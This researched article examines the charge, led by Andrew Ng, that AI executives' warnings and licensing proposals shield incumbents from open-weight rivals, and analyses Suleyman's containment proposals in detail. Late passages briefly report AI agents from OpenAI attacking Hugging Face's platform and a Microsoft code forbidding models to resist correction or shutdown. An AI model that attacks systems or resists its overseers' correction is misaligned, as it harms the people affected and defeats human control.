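# AI Executives' Books and the Charge That Their Regulatory Proposals Protect Incumbents

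## The charge and the books it is aimed at

In an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, accused large technology companies of spreading fear about artificial intelligence (AI) to protect themselves from competition. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and had taught Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Several heads of AI companies were then asking governments for regulation, and some technology executives were doing the same in books. One of these books, *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, had come out eight weeks earlier.

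According to Business Insider, Ng said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him on what he considered two bad ideas, that AI could wipe out humanity and that governments should respond with burdensome licensing. He called the combination "massively, colossally dumb" and said it would crush innovation, though he also said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

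Ng named no company in these quotations. Business Insider named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had all signed a May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear war and pandemics. They are a reasonable guess at whom Ng had in mind. But about 375 other people also signed, including academics, so signing does not by itself show that someone has a market to defend.

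### Licensing, open weights and capture

A licensing regime forbids an activity until the government permits it. Under one for AI, a company would need a permit before training or releasing a powerful model. Licensing is stricter than a reporting rule, which requires the company to tell the government what it is doing but not to get consent. It also differs from liability, which lets the company act first but makes it pay if it causes harm.

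Permits can affect competition because much of the cost of getting one does not depend on the applicant's size. A compliance bill of $10 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion a year, but it may use up a start-up's entire first funding round. Aswin Prabhakar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, said in TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* that large firms already have the capital and expertise to comply, and that the disparity "creates a moat around the established players". In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a firm's profits. Here it would protect the established firms, called incumbents, from firms trying to enter the market, called entrants.

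Ng and others in this dispute mostly use "open source" to mean open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. The weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, while other developers, including Meta and several Chinese companies, have published theirs. The term "open source" is loose, because a developer can publish weights without publishing the training data or the code.

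Ng stresses that open-weight models compete with paid ones on price. In New Delhi in October 2026, he said that a company that has spent billions on training faces "a huge competitive threat" when someone else publishes a model for nothing, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Licensing could also hurt open developers for reasons unrelated to money. A developer who has published weights cannot watch what users do with them, shut out a bad user or recall the copies, so an open developer could not qualify for a permit that required those things.

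Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The modern theory goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work. Ng alleges entry-barring capture, in which companies seek extra rules to keep competitors out. In weakening capture, companies work to remove, delay or dilute rules they dislike. A company that complains about entry-barring capture may itself be practising weakening capture.

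### Ng's case in his own words

Ng set out the argument at length later in 2023 in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. He wrote that large companies have an interest in "hyping up fear" to obtain licensing or heavy reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that non-profits raise money to fight the dangers they describe, and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. He also granted that some people who promote such fears are sincere.

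Ng also bases his objection to licensing on the difference between a technology and its applications. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car is an application of it. Regulators can define a safe car, but they cannot define a safe motor without knowing what it will drive. A two-horsepower motor can power machinery in a weapons laboratory as well as a hundred-horsepower one can. He therefore rejected rules that measure a model's risk by the computation used to train it. He instead proposed duties that grow with the number of people a product reaches, which would put most of the burden on the incumbents. A service with 100 million users would have heavy transparency obligations, while a start-up with 100 users would have few.

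The analogy's weak point is its assumption that a larger model is only a stronger version of the same neutral part. People who want to regulate models directly believe that some abilities, such as finding security flaws in software, are in the model itself, so anyone who obtains it can use them, whatever product it was meant for. Ng later moved partly towards their view on the example of security flaws.

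### LeCun, Delangue and Andreessen

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charge against specific people a day before Ng's interview appeared. In a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark on X, which Futurism quoted, he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". DailyAI quoted another line, in which LeCun said that Tegmark and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. LeCun worried most that this would leave a few companies on the American West Coast and in China in control of the systems through which people get their information.

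In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he attributed the calls for regulation to a motive other than money, a "superiority complex" among companies that think only they can be trusted to develop AI safely. An executive with that attitude would be arrogant but sincere, and the resulting rules could still shut out rivals.

The mildest version of the charge comes from Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. After Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, Delangue objected that a licence to train models would be like a licence to write code, and that it would further concentrate power. His objection concerns the rule's effects and does not depend on Altman's motives. Delangue made the same kind of case three years later in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI,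 Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), which presents competition, rather than consolidation, as essential to the industry's future.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the fullest theory of the matter in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), which borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's image of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers profited because prohibition removed their legal competitors. In AI, Andreessen wrote, the Baptists are people who truly believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money inside a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that kept out start-ups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and offers the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as proof. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with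 banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger, but that does not establish that the act made them grow.

Andreessen's essay makes two points that his opponents can use. He wrote that the Baptists serve as cover for the bootleggers even when the Baptists are right, and that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". A few pages later, however, he questioned their motives himself, suggesting that some of those who warn about AI want credit for the importance of their work, some are paid to worry, and some resemble members of a cult.

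### The books

Ng and LeCun were talking about companies and lobbying, but their argument also applies to any executive who writes a book warning of AI's dangers and recommending rules. It fits some of the three main books better than others.

*The Coming Wave* (September 2023), which Suleyman wrote with Michael Bhaskar, fits the charge best. It argues that AI and synthetic biology will spread faster than states can control them. Its measures for "containment" include licences for those who build the most powerful systems. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, but when the book came out he was running a newer entrant, Inflection AI, which had just raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents, hired him in March 2024, and he is now its AI chief.

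Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote *Genesis* (November 2024) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former research chief at Microsoft. Kissinger died a year before it appeared. The book is a broad reflection on how AI may affect politics, war, science and human dignity. Neither Schmidt nor Mundie was running an AI laboratory when it came out. Schmidt invests in AI companies, and in March 2025 he took charge of Relativity Space, a rocket maker.

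Reid Hoffman's *Superagency* (January 2025), written with Greg Beato, fits the charge worst, since most of it argues for optimism and against heavy precaution. Yet Hoffman had at least as many commercial ties as the others. He had co-founded LinkedIn and, with Suleyman, Inflection. When the book came out, he was a partner at the venture firm Greylock and a Microsoft director, and that month he announced Manas AI, a drug-discovery start-up. If commercial interest reliably led executives to raise alarm and call for licensing, his book should read like Suleyman's.

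### Three claims in one accusation

Ng's sentence about large companies creating fear contains three claims: that the danger is exaggerated, that the people who describe it have a commercial motive, and that the rules they want would keep rivals out. An argument for one is often taken as an argument for all three, but each requires different evidence.

Whether the danger is exaggerated depends on facts about AI systems. In his Senate statement, Ng tried to estimate the chance that AI would exterminate humanity within a century. He supposed that a leading system would have to adopt a goal that involves doing so (less than 1 chance in 1,000), other leading systems would have to fail to stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would have to gain the means (less than 1 in 100). Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10 million. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and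 the result is very sensitive to them. If each step had a 1 in 10 chance, the result would be 1 in 1,000. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to NDTV Profit. That is more than a million times Ng's figure, for a period a tenth as long. Hubinger's employer has an interest in the question, but that doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

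Evidence of executives' motives comes from what they say in private, when they began to say it, and whether they keep saying it when it is against their interests. In a reply to Ng reported by SiliconANGLE, Hinton offered himself as a counterexample, writing that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His case disproves the idea that the warnings are only a corporate invention, but it is weak evidence about the motives of executives who have stayed in their posts.

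The charge that regulation keeps rivals out can be checked against the text of a rule. On the day Ng's interview appeared, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Ala Shaabana, co-founder of the Opentensor Foundation, an open-AI organisation, told TechNewsWorld that any company developing models would now have to report its training and get government approval, and that only the giants would get through. In fact, the order required reports but not approval, and the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, far more than a small start-up could afford. Elon Musk, who had founded his own AI company that year, made a similar point in answer to Ng, saying that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars and "not some startup in a garage". Whether a threshold protects incumbents depends on where it is set and whether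 it is changed, because it can still catch small entrants later as computing gets cheaper, and a well-funded challenger could reach it much sooner.

None of the three claims implies another. A danger can be real even if the company describing it hopes to profit, as Andreessen allowed when he wrote of Baptists who are right. Someone may exaggerate in good faith, as Ng thinks some of his opponents do. A sincere author can recommend a rule that ruins small competitors because he has never had to run a small company under it. And a cynical executive may lobby for a rule that ends up restricting his own firm the most.

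Ng also assumes that fear of extinction produces strict regulation, but the events of that autumn only weakly support this. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* observed that Biden's order concentrated on practical harms such as weapon development, synthetic media and discrimination, while Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, played up existential risk but took a light-touch approach to regulation.

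### What a motive proves

The usual reply to the charge is that a commercial interest does not make a warning false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. On this view, it is a mistake to reject a claim because of who gains from it, and the charge is not evidence against the dangers the executives describe.

Critics can accept that and still say that the author's interest matters, because most readers of these books cannot check the claims themselves. They rely on the author's standing as someone who has seen the technology from inside, so the book is partly testimony, and testimony from an interested witness deserves less weight. In probability theory, the weight depends on how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

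Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader gives some danger a 10% chance of being real, and that a disinterested expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 31%. An executive who profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, so his warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%. A warning from an executive who would issue it whatever the facts should leave the estimate at 10%.

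An executive's self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. A reader who put the danger at 10% before the warning would have reason to lower that estimate only if the executive were less likely to warn when the danger was real than when it was not. Self-interest is also a reason to discount only the claims in a book that readers must take on trust. It does not matter when the author gives an argument or an experiment that others can check.

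Makers of dangerous products have more often denied the danger than advertised it, which suggests that a manufacturer's warning should count for more than a bystander's. At the New Delhi event, Ng listed three reasons why a business might call its own product a threat to humanity: it gets publicity, it persuades investors that the technology must be powerful, and it encourages regulators to block free competitors. If he is right, AI companies are an exception to the usual pattern, and their warnings should be discounted steeply. But the first two reasons have nothing to do with regulation, and the better they explain the warnings, the less reason there is to suppose that the companies plan to capture the regulator.

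An author's commercial interest arguably influences the remedy he proposes more than his diagnosis of the danger. The same danger could be addressed through liability, compulsory disclosure, outside testing, or licences with a high or low threshold. An executive may be right about the danger and still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the remedy that would burden his own company least. The proposed remedies therefore deserve the closest reading, and readers can compare them with the alternatives without guessing at anyone's sincerity.

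### The accusers' own interests

The people who make the charge also have money at stake. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* noted that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has backed AI start-ups including Character.AI, Hippocratic AI, Ambient.AI and Coactive. Licensing would burden start-ups like these. LeCun worked for Meta, which was relying on its open LLaMA models to compete with OpenAI and Google. TIME noted that Delangue's Hugging Face is a for-profit business with Salesforce among its investors. By July 2026, Hugging Face's recurring revenue had passed $100 million a year. A law that discouraged the release of open models would cut off much of what its platform carries.

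Ng's financial interests are more mixed. He founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and he was chief executive of Landing AI when he told a US competition conference that companies were lobbying against open source "under the guise of 'safety'", according to GovCIO Media's *Why AI Needs Open Source, Competition Amid Regulation*. He also leads AI Fund, an investment firm that builds start-ups and published his Senate statement on its website. Companies that build applications gain from cheap open models. But Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, appointed him to its board in April 2024, and Anthropic would presumably profit from any regulatory barrier to competitors.

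It is also easy to construct a bootlegger story about Ng. His letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) asks governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone. A postscript advertises a course on making applications safe, created with WhyLabs, and discloses that WhyLabs is one of AI Fund's companies. Rules on applications would presumably bring WhyLabs customers. This does not justify concluding that Ng's distinction between technology and applications is a sales device, but the inference is no worse than many that critics draw about Altman or Amodei.

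Treating both sides alike means discounting the accusers' claims that the danger is small by roughly as much as the executives' claims that it is large, and checking whether a speaker's view changed when his interests did. LeCun does reasonably well on the second test. In November 2025, when he was reportedly about to leave Meta, he accused Anthropic of using a report on an AI-driven cyberattack to frighten politicians into rules against open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. He had made the same argument in 2023, when he had a greater stake in Meta's business.

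### Where Ng stands in 2025 and 2026

Ng repeated the accusation in December 2025, writing in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models had pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including open-weight developers. In his March 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he supported a White House plan to override state laws that limit AI development. He also wrote there that he respected the honesty of anyone who sincerely feared extinction, even if he deeply disagreed with them.

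Ng made the concession in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved much better than earlier models at finding software vulnerabilities. The White House had issued an order asking frontier laboratories, those that build the most capable models, to share them with the government voluntarily. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng called the order a close call and "a reasonable compromise". He still expected defenders to come out ahead in the end, as he had told the Senate in 2023. But he now saw "a legitimate risk" in the period before they had patched what the new models could find, and he worried that lobbyists could use a real danger more effectively than they had used an imaginary one. He compared this to American states that require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair, a rule far out of proportion to a real hazard. On cybersecurity, then,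 Ng no longer says that the danger is made up, but objects to remedies that are too large for it.

The proposals had become more specific by July 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans of the three executives LeCun had named. Amodei wanted a federal agency with power to block a model's release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Critics expected all three plans to entrench the largest companies. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, accused only Anthropic. Fortune (2026) summarised his accusation as the claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

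The companies' positions differed from what Ng's account of 2023 would suggest. ComplexDiscovery reported that in late July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz were among 25 signatories of a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models. Microsoft, Suleyman's present employer, has thus publicly opposed early restrictions on the models that a strict licensing regime would hit hardest.

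Ng's tone hardened again in September, after a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher warned that the race between AI labs could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction was "much more science fiction than science" and that "this wave of PR has kicked up again", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. In New Delhi the next month, he discussed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's platform. He called it a set of engineering problems to solve, as aircraft makers had solved theirs, and credited OpenAI with now taking its agents' security much more seriously.

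## The licensing and containment proposals in The Coming Wave

Suleyman's book fits Ng's accusation more closely than the others do because he wants to keep the most powerful AI out of most people's hands. *The Coming Wave*, which he wrote with Bhaskar and narrates in the first person, describes AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) as a wave of technology that will make it far cheaper to use information to act on the world. The previous wave, they write, cut the cost of broadcasting information.

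### Why Suleyman wants to restrict access

Much of the book is about what happens when small groups gain abilities that only states used to have. Suleyman recalls a seminar where a speaker showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers, machines that make genetic material, was falling. They already cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the speaker concluded that a single person today likely "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience refused to believe it. Suleyman calls this reaction "pessimism aversion" and thinks most of the technology industry suffers from it.

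Suleyman explains the limited spread of nuclear weapons partly by their cost and complexity, but AI and DNA synthesis are getting cheaper and simpler. If anyone can launch a devastating attack, he argues, states can no longer offer their citizens the security that justifies obeying them. States may then fail or resort to total surveillance to survive, and he considers both outcomes disastrous. His alternative is containment, the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage.

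akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* quotes the book's argument at its shortest: "Democratizing access necessarily means democratizing risk." In an interview for Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), Suleyman put numbers on it. Only 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, he said, but as open-source models spread, 200 million people might be able to within a decade.

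Treating the number of people who hold the technology as the main danger affects competition before anyone drafts a rule, because it makes newcomers and open developers the problem. If the main danger were an AI that escaped its makers' control, the concern would be greatest at the largest laboratories, which train the largest models. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a podcast interview from the week the book was published, Rob Wiblin pressed Suleyman on whether Inflection, which was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, was speeding up the race he wanted to slow.

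Suleyman said that a very large training run was not dangerous in itself, because the primary threat to the nation-state was "the proliferation of power" and not the existence of the models. He added that others would build such models whether or not he took part. He also called centralised power "equally bad", because it could lead to authoritarian rule. The position is coherent, but it implied that his own company's main activity was not dangerous in itself.

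### The ten steps

Suleyman arranges the proposals in his last chapter as concentric circles that start in the laboratory and widen to include the whole public. He says no single step is enough.

| Step | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | An "Apollo program" of safety research, a legal minimum for safety's share of corporate research budgets, a dependable off switch |
| 2. Audits | Outside testing, records of harmful incidents, identity checks on customers |
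| 3. Choke points | Use of bottlenecks in chips and cloud computing to slow development |
| 4. Makers | Critics who build the technology themselves |
| 5. Businesses | Company structures that join profit to a social purpose |
| 6. Governments | Licences for developers, technical expertise inside the state, new taxes on capital |
| 7. Alliances | Treaties and an international audit body |
| 8. Culture | Open admission of failures, more caution before publishing research |
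| 9. Movements | Public pressure, including citizens' assemblies |
| 10. Coherence | Making the other nine steps reinforce one another |

The licence is one item in a long list. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Coming Wave* (2023) singled out the licence and the off switch, and summarised Suleyman as saying that regulation is the key to avoiding dystopia. Suleyman is less confident in regulation than this summary suggests. He writes that "Saying 'Regulation!'" is the easy part, that legislatures take years while the technology changes weekly, and that "Regulation alone is not enough."

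### Licences

Suleyman would let only "responsible certified developers" produce the most sophisticated AI systems, DNA synthesizers and quantum computers. To keep a licence, a developer would have to meet binding security and safety standards, carry out risk assessments, keep records and closely monitor its systems in use. The requirements would become stricter as the technology became more capable.

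The monitoring condition alone would exclude open-weight developers. For everyone else, the effect of the licence depends mostly on the meaning of "most sophisticated", which Suleyman does not quantify. The choice of measure also matters. Suleyman writes, for example, that Inflection could match the performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a system one twenty-fifth the size. A licence based on size would have missed the smaller system, whereas one based on a fixed level of ability would have caught both, and would have reached smaller and smaller firms as that ability became cheaper to produce.

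Suleyman gave more detail in interviews in September 2023, though he did not always describe the same licence. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he wanted government to license powerful AI systems and pointed to aviation, where "an extremely strict licensing regime" had made aircraft "unbelievably safe". Axios also reported that he thought the reasoning behind American export controls on China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. Of his proposals, this comes closest to an explicit restriction on entry.

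Suleyman saw a commercial benefit in strict rules too. *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (Confino, 2023) reports his argument that without safety protocols, passengers would never have trusted airlines, and the airlines would have lost business. His own definition of a contained technology, as one whose ways of failing people know and manage, complicates the comparison. Aircraft largely meet that definition, so an inspector knows what to look for. Suleyman believes AI does not meet it yet, and an examiner of AI systems would have a much harder job.

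In the same round of interviews, Suleyman suggested a narrower licence for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own code to become more capable. Confino quotes him as saying that "maybe that should even be a licensed activity," like handling anthrax or nuclear materials. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not working on recursive self-improvement or autonomous systems. A licence for either would have constrained any rival pursuing that work but not, at the time, his own company. It is just as possible that he kept Inflection away from that work because he thought it dangerous.

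The timing Suleyman proposed can also be read as either a burden on his own company, Inflection, or an advantage to it. He told Axios that he would rather act too early and "slow down some innovation" than regulate late, and that companies would welcome government involvement once their models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection expected to train models of that size within 18 months. On those figures, oversight would have begun in early 2025, just as Inflection reached the level that called for it. Inflection would have been among the first firms to bear the burden of regulation, but it would also have met the requirements before most others reached that level.

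### What he wanted made mandatory

Wiblin asked Suleyman which of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 should become law. Suleyman named three measures, none of them a licence. He wanted "scale audits", which would require a company to disclose the size of its latest model, and a framework for dangerous abilities, such as coaching users to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also wanted to keep AI out of electioneering, so that a chatbot could not tell users whom to vote for or even compare two candidates.

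The first proposal is a reporting rule that takes little effort to follow. Suleyman followed it himself by telling Wiblin how many advanced Nvidia chips Inflection was using (6,000, rising to 22,000 by December), and he urged Google DeepMind to publish the computation behind its Gemini model. He aimed the election rule at the largest suppliers, naming Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but conceded that people would use open models for campaigning anyway.

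### Audits, choke points and an international inspector

The audits Suleyman proposes in the book go well beyond disclosing a model's size. He wants outside experts to attack systems in controlled conditions to find out how they fail, a practice known as red teaming, with governments funding some of the teams. He also proposes tracking the large data sets used in training, "particularly open-source data sets". Companies that let other businesses build on their models would have to run "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that banks make before opening an account. A firm that sells access through its own servers can run these checks, but a developer that has published its weights cannot, because it has no customers to check.

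The third step uses choke points, which are stages of the supply chain that a few firms control. Suleyman takes the term from Chinese complaints about dependence on foreign technology. His model is the American decision of 7 October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC dominates their manufacture, and ASML dominates the supply of the machines that make them. Six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing. Suleyman writes that pressure at these points could slow the wave for a while, giving time to build better defences, write better laws and test the off switch.

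Competition authorities usually treat this kind of concentration as a problem, but it suits Suleyman's purpose because a government can supervise six cloud companies much more easily than six hundred. He does not argue for keeping these markets concentrated, but a containment policy that depended on choke points would give regulators a reason to be wary of new suppliers.

The seventh step includes an AI Audit Authority, an international body that would monitor and verify. Suleyman writes that he would start with a body of this kind "rather than" one that "directly regulates, builds, or controls technology". National governments would keep the power to refuse a licence, so a company's access to a market would depend on the rules of its own country and of the countries where it sold.

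In one of the book's less noticed steps, Suleyman urges critics to build technology instead of only commenting on it. "Credible critics must be practitioners," he writes. Critics who did this would understand the systems better. But building frontier models takes a great deal of money, so the rule would also give the companies that have it a special claim to advise on their own regulation. Suleyman told Axios that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of the older technology and social media companies. LeCun was referring to this sort of attitude when he spoke of a superiority complex.

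### The call to ban open-source models

Suleyman is blunter about open source than about licences. In a passage near the end of the last chapter, which a reader copied onto LibraryThing's *Mustafa Suleyman* page, he calls open source "a boon to technological development" but not an appropriate philosophy for powerful AI models or synthetic organisms, and says "here it should be banned". Elsewhere in the book he recommends computer-security measures to limit the copying of model weights.

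Suleyman softened his warning about open-source models in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said he had been warning about "naive open source – in 20 years' time", not about the models of 2023. He thought Meta had done no material harm by releasing Llama 2, then one of the strongest open-weight models, and said it was "actually good that they're out there". He argued that dangerous knowledge was already available on the web and that removing the safety training from a published model took real expertise. He expected open models to stay two to three years behind the best closed ones for at least five years.

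But he gave a much earlier date in the same answer. He said the models that worried him were two to four orders of magnitude (100 to 10,000 times) larger than current ones, and that companies would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. By that forecast, models in the middle of that range would exist by about September 2026. A start-up that read only the phrase about 20 years would have been misled about how soon he might want its releases stopped.

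He also did not claim to know how a ban would work. He quoted a critic who had compared it to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, and called this "a very good rebuttal". He told Axios that people could keep control of AI even if a model were "completely open source and online", because the internet was well policed. If he is right about that, the case for a ban is weaker.

Suleyman then raised the charge against himself, saying the argument was "not great coming from someone like me" because he had raised so much money, and that he could see how it looked as though he was "reinforcing my own success". He still believed he was right, "even though it is a bit of a total conflict of interest", and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin said that he did not run an AI company and that he agreed. Because Wiblin had no such conflict, his agreement is better evidence for the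 argument than Suleyman's sincerity, though it is only one person's opinion.

### Proposals that would cost large firms money

Several of the ten steps would take money or freedom from successful AI companies. The most direct is the legal minimum for spending on safety, which is set as a percentage of a company's research budget. The required spending would grow with that budget, unlike the fixed cost of a licence application.

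The tax proposals go further, and would hurt any company that sells automation, including Suleyman's own at the time. He writes that the United States taxes labour at an average rate of 25 percent, but equipment and software at only 5 percent. On those figures, the tax system rewards companies for replacing people with machines. He wants to move the burden from labour to capital, partly through a tax on automation, and to have countries cooperate to tax giant businesses across borders. He also suggests that companies might hand over a fixed portion of their value as a public dividend, to keep wealth from concentrating.

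Suleyman's ideas on corporate form come from his experience at DeepMind and Inflection. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. He told 80,000 Hours that Google's parent company lost its nerve after a separate outside ethics council collapsed within about a week amid protests by staff and others against one of its members. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a social purpose alongside profit. He writes that containment "needs a new generation of corporations", but that making such structures work is incredibly hard.

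The sixth step would also strengthen government in its dealings with large firms. Suleyman wants states to build technology themselves instead of relying on contractors, because "Ownership gives control." A regulator with its own engineers would depend less on information from the industry.

### The book on corporate power

Suleyman takes the power of large companies seriously. He expects some private corporations to outgrow many nation-states, and he calls today's largest "empires of a sort". He does not predict a new East India Company, the trading firm that came to rule much of India. He argues that the coming wave will centralise and decentralise power at the same time, as the internet did: "Everyone can build a website, but there's only one Google."

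Suleyman uses the critics' word "capture" himself. He is certain that large corporations will challenge the state, but writes that how they will "rub against, capture, and reengineer the state" is an open question. *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels's review for Noema Magazine, therefore read the book as a call to govern both "the giants and the tribes".

For the tribes, meaning the many small holders of power, Suleyman proposes licences, a ban and control of the supply chain, which would stop people from obtaining the technology. But for the giants he proposes taxes, audits and better company charters, which would leave them in business. The chapter ends with a one-line summary of each step, and none mentions competition or breaking up large firms. A licensing system would also have a few companies constantly negotiating with the officials who decide whether they may operate, which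 is one way companies might capture a state.

### What reviewers said

Reviewers mostly judged whether the policy chapter would work. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave* (2024), called the proposals "the most provocative and problematic aspect of the book" and thought many of them naive. They argued that an international safety programme, unlike the Apollo programme with its clear engineering goal, would have to deal with people who disagree about what they want. They doubted that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. They wondered whether Suleyman was practising the pessimism aversion he complains of, but did not suggest that he stood to gain from the proposals.

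Many members of the forum LessWrong fear that AI could escape human control. *Book review*, posted there, called the advice "vaguely good, but likely too ordinary" for the size of the problem. It also said that one could only guess what Suleyman meant by containment. That is a little unfair, as he defines the term early in the book, though broadly enough to cover almost any restriction. Raspberry Pi Official Magazine's reviewer instead thought the book exaggerated the difficulty of containment, because ordinary regulation had already contained cars, guns and electrical wiring, though slowly and imperfectly.

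The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future* came closest to accusing Suleyman of self-interest. The review put his fortune at roughly half a billion dollars and noted that he was in the small group that met President Biden in July 2023 to discuss AI regulation. It described the loudest voices on AI as rich technologists who think they should "make the decisions as well as the profit", and recommended the book on the principle "know your enemy". But its complaint was about wealth and influence in general, and it did not claim that licences would protect Inflection. Publishers Weekly used the word "self-serving", but about Suleyman's account of DeepMind's achievements.

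Matt, a start-up founder, wrote in the newsletter post *The Coming Wave vs. Open Source* that Suleyman was advocating a world that would "spell the end of open-source development" and lead to "an oligopoly of closed-API companies", meaning a few firms that sell access to models they do not release. Suleyman proposes ending open-source development only for powerful models, and the oligopoly is Matt's prediction, not part of the proposal. Although his own business used open models, Matt thought this outcome was worth accepting to save liberal democracy if the danger was as great as Suleyman said.

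People with large technology fortunes also praised the book. Suleyman and Bhaskar's website for it carries endorsements from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and from Schmidt, who also launched the book in New York. The site also quotes praise from academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so the endorsements did not come only from people with a commercial interest.

### Suleyman's statements since 2023

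In January 2024, two months before he moved to Microsoft, Suleyman (2024) again presented containment as the answer to disinformation, job losses and bad actors in *Containment for AI*. By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he was arguing that training a model to follow human goals was not enough, and that developers also had to limit its autonomy and the tools it could reach, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*. Containment, which in *The Coming Wave* had mainly meant keeping powerful systems away from dangerous people, now meant keeping the systems themselves under control, and the leading laboratories would be the first companies to need it.

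Suleyman also changed the remedies he emphasised. On 14 September his unit published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of about 15,000 words. The code would forbid Microsoft's models from resisting correction or shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. TecnoAndroid reported that it also provides for independent checks and for thresholds based on training computation. The code binds only Microsoft, which will use it to guide model development from 2027. Suleyman wants Microsoft to be releasing state-of-the-art models by then, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*.

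Suleyman asked the whole industry to cooperate. "Now's the time for coordination," he said in an interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, explaining that this meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". That is close to the scale audits of 2023 and much weaker than a licence. He listed several obstacles, starting with the choice of a neutral third party. Coordination among rivals also raises a competition problem. Herrera noted that AI executives had said a joint slowdown would need government consent to avoid breaking antitrust law.

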